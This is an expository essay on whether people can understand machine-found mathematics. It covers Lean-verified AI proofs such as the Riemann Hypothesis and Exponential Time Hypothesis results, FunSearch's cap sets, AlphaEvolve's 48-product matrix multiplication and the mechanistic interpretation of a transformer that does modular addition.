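Wolfram may be right, but his evidence is thin. He studied the output of provers that aren't designed to produce clear or even short proofs. His own prover most often returned four-step proofs of lemmas that he knew could be proved in two steps. Searching a machine's proof for patterns can also miss a simple reason why the theorem is true, as it might with a resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle. Wolfram says progress will probably need a serious new idea, of the kind that took mathematicians centuries to find in other fields.

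The example does show that a proof can be short enough to read and still be hard to understand. The Pythagorean triples proof is far too long for anyone to read, but a patient person could work through this proof's 104 steps in a few days and still not know why the prover took them.

### The Robbins conjecture

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations about "or" and "not" are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra. Two of them say that the order and grouping of "or" don't matter. The third is *n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x*, where + means "or" and *n* means "not". In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover EQP showed that the three equations are enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) quotes a 1996 newspaper report saying that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it.

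Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to find two elements with one special property, and McCune's program, EQP, found them. The machine's part of the argument was short. Within two years Bernd Dahn had published a reworked version for human readers, and Louis Kauffman later rewrote it in a notation that let him follow it by hand. Neither had to work out what the proof was for, because Winker's reduction had made it part of an argument that people understood, whereas Wolfram's proof is not part of any such argument.

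### Lean and the 722 manuscripts

In 2026 language models began to settle problems that mathematicians cared about far more. A model can write a false proof that reads well, so AI companies have relied on Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean's large front end translates what a person or model writes into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, so only the kernel has to be correct for the result to be trustworthy.

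Checkers of this kind can give more certainty than human referees. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years, twelve referees said they were 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, and the project finished in 2014.

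OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes how an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean. Scientific American reports that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of its most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper citation. They had to read the paper to find this, because Lean doesn't check where an idea came from.

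The same issue arose in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Three of their results had Lean proofs, and they held back another because its check was unfinished. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied. In November the two men announced a stronger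 solution of their own.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the manuscripts answer about 9 per cent of the problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

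OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs and warned that the others might contain errors. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that three manuscripts were soon withdrawn, none of which had a Lean proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, says he downloaded every Lean proof in the release and checked that each was internally consistent, without understanding any of them. His check did not test whether each formal statement matches the problem it is meant to represent. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

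Readers have complained about the writing. The mathematician who wrote the Information Age article describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader's reaction to one paper, but OpenAI seems to have seen the difficulty, since it had people edit one of the most important manuscripts for readability.

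### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann Hypothesis

That manuscript presented a partial result on the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part ½. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers closely tied to the primes, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. OpenAI's model produced a purported proof that no zero has a real part above ⅞.

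On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no ordinary paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean", which Xataka applies to this one:

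- **Is the statement the right one?** Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which fits on one line. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. Andrew Sutherland's rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte.
- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** A separate tool compared the two and confirmed that it does.
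- **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs of their own correctness, like the verified checker for the Pythagorean triples.

As with the triples, people only have to read the statement themselves, here one line and its definitions. The Clay Institute is more cautious and still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

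Nobody has read the whole proof. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge says, in the announcement reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the argument descends from Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov counted how many times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, and Claude suggested imitating them with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge chose the direction and the analogy, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. So at least one person has an outline of the proof, but that is far short of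 an account others could follow and use.

The proof may not stay opaque for long. Alpöge expected others to simplify it massively. He first put the written argument at 250,000 pages, but WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called this number a joke and said the Lean code obviously contains a lot of rubbish. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told the magazine that mathematicians working together could get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines by the end of November. If that report is right, more than 99 per cent of the original was unnecessary, and its length was a poor measure of how complicated the theorem is.

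### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A readable account of another machine result appeared almost at once. The result concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has at most three items. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that there is some number *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables.

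OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had refuted this, and Anthropic published a proof of its own within hours. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any *c* the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps. The best earlier bound for 3-SAT is about 1.307ⁿ. If the unknown constant were 1, the new bound would drop below it only at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so users of SAT solvers will notice no difference. The result also leaves open whether a truly fast method for SAT exists, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for other hard problems such as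 the travelling salesman.

The evidence for the refutation is strong but not yet complete. OpenAI has a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the work but, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, warned against treating their involvement as certification. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described their verdict as pending on 7 November. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it "safe to assume" that the hypothesis was false.

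People did a lot of work to make the proof readable. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three scientists spent ten days clarifying it before OpenAI published it. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then wrote simpler versions, giving up the best running time for clarity. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, by the consultant John D. Cook (2026), quotes the abstract of Kintali's version, a "simplified exposition of OpenAI's proof". Kintali's version shows only that for every ε above zero, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power of ε*n* steps, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

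Kintali's abstract lists four ingredients, some of which were familiar. One is sparsification, which Impagliazzo and Paturi had themselves developed with Francis Zane. It splits a formula into several, each with few clauses relative to its number of variables. Another is rational interpolation, which recovers a ratio of two polynomials from its values. By 22 November, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

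So a model can find a proof whose ideas people can follow, even if its first written form hides them. This proof was probably easier to follow because it centres on an algorithm, which people can describe in stages, and because experts already knew some of the tools. The Riemann proof is a harder test because it is much longer and draws on a much larger body of mathematics.

### What proofs are for

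Like Heule, who wants mathematicians to value trust more, Wolfram is willing to accept "black-box theorems", which people know to be true without knowing why. He would add them to mathematics as if they were axioms. Mathematics would become more like an experimental science, and its applications would hardly suffer.

The Riemann Hypothesis partly supports them. Hundreds of theorems assume it, as Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* notes. If the Lean proof is right, those theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption, without anyone having had to read the proof.

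In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that his profession should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. In the last stage of digestion, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes an open letter in which more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned that the race to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics. Saha has a more practical reason for wanting proofs to be understood. He thinks mathematicians who understood the Riemann proof could extend it, start new fields from it and make the next conjectures.

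Knowing that a proof is correct can be insufficient even for someone who cares only about results, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis. Many of them show that if it holds, some other problem has no fast algorithm. Now that the hypothesis has almost certainly failed, those conclusions are neither proved nor refuted. To find out which of them also fail, researchers need to know how the new algorithm works and whether its method applies to the other problems. Impagliazzo told The News International (*AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*) that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

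A defender of black-box theorems could reply that AI models might also extend the methods behind them. Alpöge says that his and Claude's method easily extends to the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and the certified code covers a version of it. If models can reuse their own ideas, mathematics can advance without people understanding the proofs. People would need to understand them only to take part, or to decide for themselves which questions to ask next. Tao and the Fields medallists seem to regard these as the main reasons for doing mathematics.

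### Can brute force settle only simple statements?

Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that AI would not make open questions easy to settle. They examined the Robbins proof, the Pythagorean triples proof and a language model's improvement to a bound in combinatorics. They said all three methods were refinements of brute force, because they generated candidates and tested them. All three results were also of a logically simple kind, called Σ⁰₁.

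A Σ⁰₁ statement has the form "there is a finite object with a property that a program can check". If the statement is true, a long enough search will find such an object. For the triples, the object is a number *n* for which every colouring of 1 to *n* fails, and 7,825 is one such number. For the Robbins conjecture, the object is a derivation. Dean and Naibo concluded that methods of this kind can decide only statements of low complexity.

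The 2026 results don't fit that conclusion. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a certain inequality holds for every whole number, so checking numbers one at a time could refute it but never prove it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is even further from Σ⁰₁, because it alternates "for every" and "there is": for every ε, there is an algorithm that solves every formula within a certain time.

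Dean and Naibo could correctly answer that the machine was searching for a proof, and "this statement has a proof in Lean" is always Σ⁰₁, whatever the statement is. This saves the argument but makes the restriction trivial, because every theorem with a formal proof satisfies it.

Brute force is also a doubtful description of Claude's approach. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares it to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. But Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, based his analysis on an automatic classification of the proof's steps. Wolfram's prover was tracking over a million candidates by the end of a 104-step proof. A prover that generated candidates so indiscriminately could not have finished a proof as long as Alpöge's, even in its compressed form. Claude must have been very selective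 about what to try, and Alpöge's account of the analogy with Stepanov's argument suggests the same.

Dean and Naibo's central argument still holds. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, and nothing that happened in 2026 affects that theorem. But the theorem is about all statements, much as NP-completeness is about the hardest formulas. The 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model were ones people had thought worth asking, and we can't tell from the theorem how many of those are out of reach.

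## Searches that return short programs and algorithms

Lean accepts a proof whether it is 76,000 lines long or 17 million, so a search that only has to satisfy a proof checker can return something nobody is able to read. Researchers can instead set up a search to return a short program that builds the answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that works this way. FunSearch broke a record in combinatorics, and the researchers learned something by reading the program that built the record-breaking answer.

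### The cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of points, no three of which lie on a line. Each point in *n* dimensions is a string of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to all zeros. Addition works digit by digit and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3, so 2 + 2 is 1 and 1 + 2 is 0.

In two dimensions there are nine points, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any of the other five points would complete a line. For example, 22 completes a line with 00 and 11, because the three sum to 00 modulo 3. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points. In the card game Set, the 81 cards correspond to the points in four dimensions, and at most 20 cards can be on the table without a valid set among them.

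Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. Trying every possibility was infeasible, since there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of the points, according to *X-evolve* (2025). Checking the answer is easy because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

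### How FunSearch works

People write an evaluator, which scores a solution, and a skeleton, which is the fixed part of the program. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty set and adds points in order of priority, skipping any point that would complete a line, so the result is always a valid cap set. Its score is its size. The search changes only the priority function, which assigns a number to each point and initially gives every point the same priority.

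The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks two priority functions from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a new function with nothing in it.
3. A language model writes the new function.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with that function and scores the result.
5. The function goes into the database, unless it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid answer.

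The database holds ten populations so that one mediocre idea can't spread to all of them. Every four hours, the system deletes the five worst populations and restarts each from the best program in one of the other five. A typical result took about a million programs, but only four of 140 runs reached 512.

The language model, Codey, had no special training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe it used little of the context and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Dean and Naibo also doubt that it understood anything about cap sets.

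### What people learned from the program

The researchers first looked at the 512 points in the order in which the skeleton had added them. To their surprise, the first 128 contained no zeros. There are 256 points without zeros, so they wanted to know which half the program had chosen. They found a clue in the priority function, which checked whether the second digit matched the eighth, the third the seventh, and the fourth the sixth. The researchers called these matches reflections, and found that the chosen points were exactly those with at least two reflections.

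The next 256 points have four non-zero digits, and the last 128 have five. Reflections help describe these groups too, and the researchers wrote a construction of the whole set that doesn't need the priority function. They noticed that it resembles the Hill cap, the best possible cap set in six dimensions.

The construction, printed in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, is readable but partly arbitrary. It lists 24 permitted positions for the non-zero digits in the second group and eight for the zeros in the last, with no reason given for either list. It also doesn't show whether a set of 513 is possible. So people understand the solution fairly well but only partly understand why it works.

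Reading a second program helped more. Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. For large *n*, it has roughly *C*ⁿ points, where *C* is an unknown constant. Before FunSearch, *C* was known to be between 2.2180 and 2.756. Lower bounds on *C* come from "admissible sets", collections of digit strings that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 strings of twelve digits, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

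The researchers noticed that the new priority function treated the twelve digits as four groups of three. Rotating the digits within any group left the priority unchanged, and the admissible set had the same symmetry. They then changed the skeleton to build only symmetric sets, which made the search much smaller and raised the bound to 2.2202. *X-evolve* has since reached 2.2203, using an admissible set of 1,270,863 strings.

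The team also tried a SAT solver on five admissible-set problems of increasing size. It solved only the smallest without help, while FunSearch solved four. The solver solved three when given constraints that mathematicians had worked out by hand. FunSearch solved all five once it used the symmetry that people had found in a program it had generated.

FunSearch's programs can also be useful in themselves. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch found rules that do this only when the item would nearly fill the bin, and otherwise leave a larger space that a later item could use. A non-specialist could follow the main idea. On a test with 100,000 items, the standard rule used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per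 cent more.

### A longer program that was easier to read

The symmetry was easier to see in a second version of the program, which the researchers got by running FunSearch again with a tiny penalty for each high-priority string that the skeleton had to skip. They reasoned that a function would be clearer if it described the admissible set more exactly and relied less on the skeleton. The new function had nine conditions instead of four, and the supplement reports that it showed the groups of three more clearly.

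This is a small working example of Hubinger's idea of making legibility part of the score, though it is far from the automated design that Flint hoped for. It involved one program, and the people who judged it clearer had also designed the penalty. Still, the clearer program was the longer one, so a search that simply preferred short programs might have discarded it.

### Why seven products are better than eight

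Matrix multiplication is a case where search has returned something short that is much harder to learn from. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose the first matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and the second has rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product is another 2×2 matrix:

- top row: *ae* + *bg* and *af* + *bh*
- bottom row: *ce* + *dg* and *cf* + *dh*

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

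- *p*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- *p*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- *p*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- *p*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- *p*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- *p*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- *p*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The top-right entry is *p*₃ + *p*₅ = *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*. The other three are *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇, *p*₂ + *p*₄ and *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₆.

The letters in Strassen's method can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. Adding two large blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them, so saving one multiplication is worth many extra additions. A program can use the same method on each of the seven block products, and so on down to single numbers. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this takes ten rounds and about 282 million multiplications of numbers, compared with 1.07 billion by the ordinary method. The method doesn't help when multiplying a single pair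 of 2×2 matrices by hand, because it needs more additions than the ordinary method.

### Forty-eight products for 4×4 matrices

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products, and people had long wondered whether fewer would do. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, found a method with 47, but it works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because it relies on terms cancelling that don't cancel for ordinary numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) then reported in *AlphaEvolve* a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. DeepMind's successor to FunSearch found it.

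| Method | Products | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Any number system |
| Strassen's, used twice (1969) | 49 | Any number system |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers, which include the real numbers |
| A later version without complex numbers (2025) | 48 | Any number system that contains ½ |

Some older methods use fewer than 49 products, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't be repeated in the same way. For matrices with 1,024 rows, going from 49 products to 48 saves about 10 per cent of the multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 sizes of matrix multiplication it was tried on and improved it for 14.

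A method with 48 products fits in three tables of coefficients. Two specify which entries of each matrix to add before multiplying, and the third specifies how to combine the products. The three tables contain 2,304 numbers in total. A computer can quickly check them by expanding the products and comparing 4,096 coefficients. But the tables don't explain why 48 products are enough, or whether 47 might be.

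Reading the program that found the tables doesn't explain them either. FunSearch had evolved a function that constructs the answer, while AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for it by gradient descent. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, penalties for coefficients far from whole or half numbers, and other refinements. An engineer can follow each change, but the changes concern how to search for tables in general. As with a SAT solver, someone can understand the program well and still learn little about the answer it finds.

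### Simplifying the tables

Later papers made the result more general and simpler. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Its algorithm needed 48 products plus 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced those 315 operations to 204.

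They did so by searching a family of equivalent methods, related by transformations that turn one correct set of tables into another. One member has only 624 non-zero coefficients, compared with 1,072 in the 2025 version. In both of the new versions they print, the tables for the left and right matrices are the same except for the order of the rows and columns and some changes of sign. This symmetry is probably the closest thing so far to an insight into the method. It makes the method easier to describe but doesn't explain why 48 products are enough.

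The simplification also matters in practice. Based on the leading terms of Dumas and colleagues' operation counts, the 2025 version would beat a good version of Strassen's method only on matrices with more than about 4 × 10¹⁸ rows. The simplified version, with 204 extra operations, lowers that threshold to about 24 million rows. If both methods first re-encode the matrices in a more convenient form, it falls to roughly 4,500. The simplification itself relied partly on search, because finding the shortest sequence of additions is NP-hard.

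An algorithm may still get a better explanation after it is found. Julian Laderman's 1976 method multiplies 3×3 matrices using 23 multiplications, and a later paper showed how to construct it from Strassen's algorithm.

### Later systems and longer programs

Several groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Repeating FunSearch's record is no longer a reliable test, because newer models may have seen the winning program in training, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out.

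Some newer results are less readable. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns the smallest exponent *ω* for which large *n*×*n* matrices can be multiplied in about *n* to the power of *ω* steps. AlphaEvolve modifies an optimization program, which runs for about five hours and returns an upper bound on *ω*. The researchers then confirm the bound using exact fractions. The bound limits the number of steps needed, but it doesn't give people a short list of products like Strassen's.

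The programs have also become longer. Novikov and colleagues say that FunSearch evolved up to 10 or 20 lines in a single function, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined how such programs change during a search, recording 121 runs of 100 rounds each on four systems. On mathematical problems, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting one and contained 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming-contest problems, which started from long programs, the size hardly changed.

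Much of the search reworked existing code. About 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, and the most common kind of edit was adjusting constants. When Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through a run and adjusted only their constants, 13 of 15 matched or beat the run's final best score. This suggests that many of the late gains on these problems came from better constants. They didn't test whether people could follow the programs, but the growing number of constants suggests that they were becoming harder to follow. A reader can see that a function multiplies by 0.98, but it may be impossible to say why 0.98 is better than 0.97.

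### Why FunSearch's answers were short

Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch, loosely speaking, looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity. One of their admissible sets contains more than 200,000 strings, but a few lines of code generate it. They attribute FunSearch's success on large problems mainly to this bias toward compact answers. The bias could have several sources, and the experiments only partly separate them.

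The output format partly explains why these results can be understood. Most sets of points have no short description, so any set that a 20-line program builds is unusually simple to describe. A program can also treat several groups of digits alike with one loop, while treating each group differently takes more code. This probably explains why all three runs that found a complete 12-digit admissible set found a symmetric one, although fewer than 1 per cent of such sets are symmetric, according to the supplement. Three complete sets picked at random would all be symmetric less than once in a million times. But the format doesn't guarantee a readable program, because Python code can also contain a huge table or a confusing set of constants.

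FunSearch also explicitly favours short programs, but only weakly, and only when choosing between programs with identical scores. The published formula has a sign error and would favour longer programs, but the intention is clear. If one program is half as long as another, the system is about 1.6 times as likely to pick it for a prompt, and the advantage can never exceed a factor of 2.7. The researchers tested FunSearch without its skeleton, evolution, separate populations and two-program prompts. They didn't report a test without the preference for short programs, so its contribution is unknown.

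Later systems don't necessarily have such a preference. AlphaEvolve's users can choose to have a language model grade programs for simplicity and add the grade to the score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes program length as one of the traits that AlphaEvolve uses to keep its population varied, which would protect some long programs as well as short ones.

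The language model is another likely source of readability, because it learned from code that people wrote for other people to read. When the researchers replaced it with random edits, the search did much worse. On a problem where a complete admissible set has 3,003 strings, the search with random edits was still at least 240 strings short after more than 50 million programs. This shows that the model helped the search succeed, but not how much it contributed to readability.

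Whether a search returns a short program may depend most on the choice of problem. The best previously known cap sets were highly structured, so there was good reason to hope for a short program. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a function that constructs the answer works best when good answers are symmetric, and that evolving a search program works better when they aren't. If researchers choose the format this way, the readable programs will mostly come from problems that suit them. Experts also do a lot to shape the problem beforehand. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

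A stricter test would give FunSearch a problem with no pattern to find. For example, it could search a single large random network for the biggest group of points with no links between them. A short program might still find a fairly large group, but there would be no reason to expect it to reveal anything like the symmetry of the admissible sets.

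## Small neural networks taken apart

FunSearch returns a program that people can read, but training a neural network returns only weights, and the largest networks have too many for anyone to study one by one. Some researchers have therefore trained small networks on simple tasks. If people can fully explain any trained network, they should be able to explain one of these. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network by identifying the computations inside it.

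### How training sets the weights

A network turns its input into a list of numbers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, often replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer scores every possible answer, and the network picks the one with the highest score. A transformer also has attention, a step that calculates how much of each part of the input to pass on.

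Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures the error, and it is close to zero when the right answer scores far above the others. Gradient descent adjusts the weights thousands of times to reduce the loss. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so only weights that keep reducing the loss stay large. The procedure doesn't specify how to solve the task.

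### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 12, 10 + 3 = 1, as on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The sizes they give imply about 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

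The network adds by rotation, which is easier to illustrate with a smaller modulus. Modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 2, which is the correct answer because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

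cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

For 5 and 4, this is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on this circle its neighbours score 0.62, which is uncomfortably close. So the network repeats the calculation on other circles, where counting up by one moves two places round, or three, and adds the scores:

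| Possible answer | One place | Two places | Three places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each column is a wave. The waves all peak at 2 and cancel one another everywhere else. Modulo 113, a single wave would be nearly useless, because the two closest wrong answers score 0.998. But the network uses five waves, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places, and each wave gives its highest wrong scores to different answers.

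### The evidence for the rotation account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves in the table of numbers that the network uses to represent its inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any real extent, and the later layers used five of those. The network gives 113 scores to each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in all, and a formula with five cosine waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in those scores.

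A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how it produces them, so the experiments that altered the network are more convincing. Removing any one of the five waves from the scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding to the loss. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, didn't change the accuracy.

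Such formulas fitted the other 79 neurons less well, and the researchers left those neurons unchanged in that experiment. They say they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, which seems fair, although they didn't account for every neuron equally well. The work also took a lot of manual effort.

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers watch it develop. The network spent roughly the first 1,400 passes memorizing. The rotation method then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Weight decay removed the memorized answers only after that. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never got beyond memorizing. The penalty was meant to keep the weights small, not to make the network legible, but on this task the method with smaller weights was also the one people could explain.

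### Other networks, other methods

Some networks learn modular addition without using this method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to always mix the two inputs equally, both on addition modulo 59. The standard transformer used rotation, which the paper calls the Clock method.

The other network took the midpoint of the two points on the circle. In the modulo 7 example, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction 231.4°. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, as before, and so the answer 2. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza method, because the possible answers divide the inside of the circle into slices. The method works poorly when two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to tell. The network made up for this by using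 several circles. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores on a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

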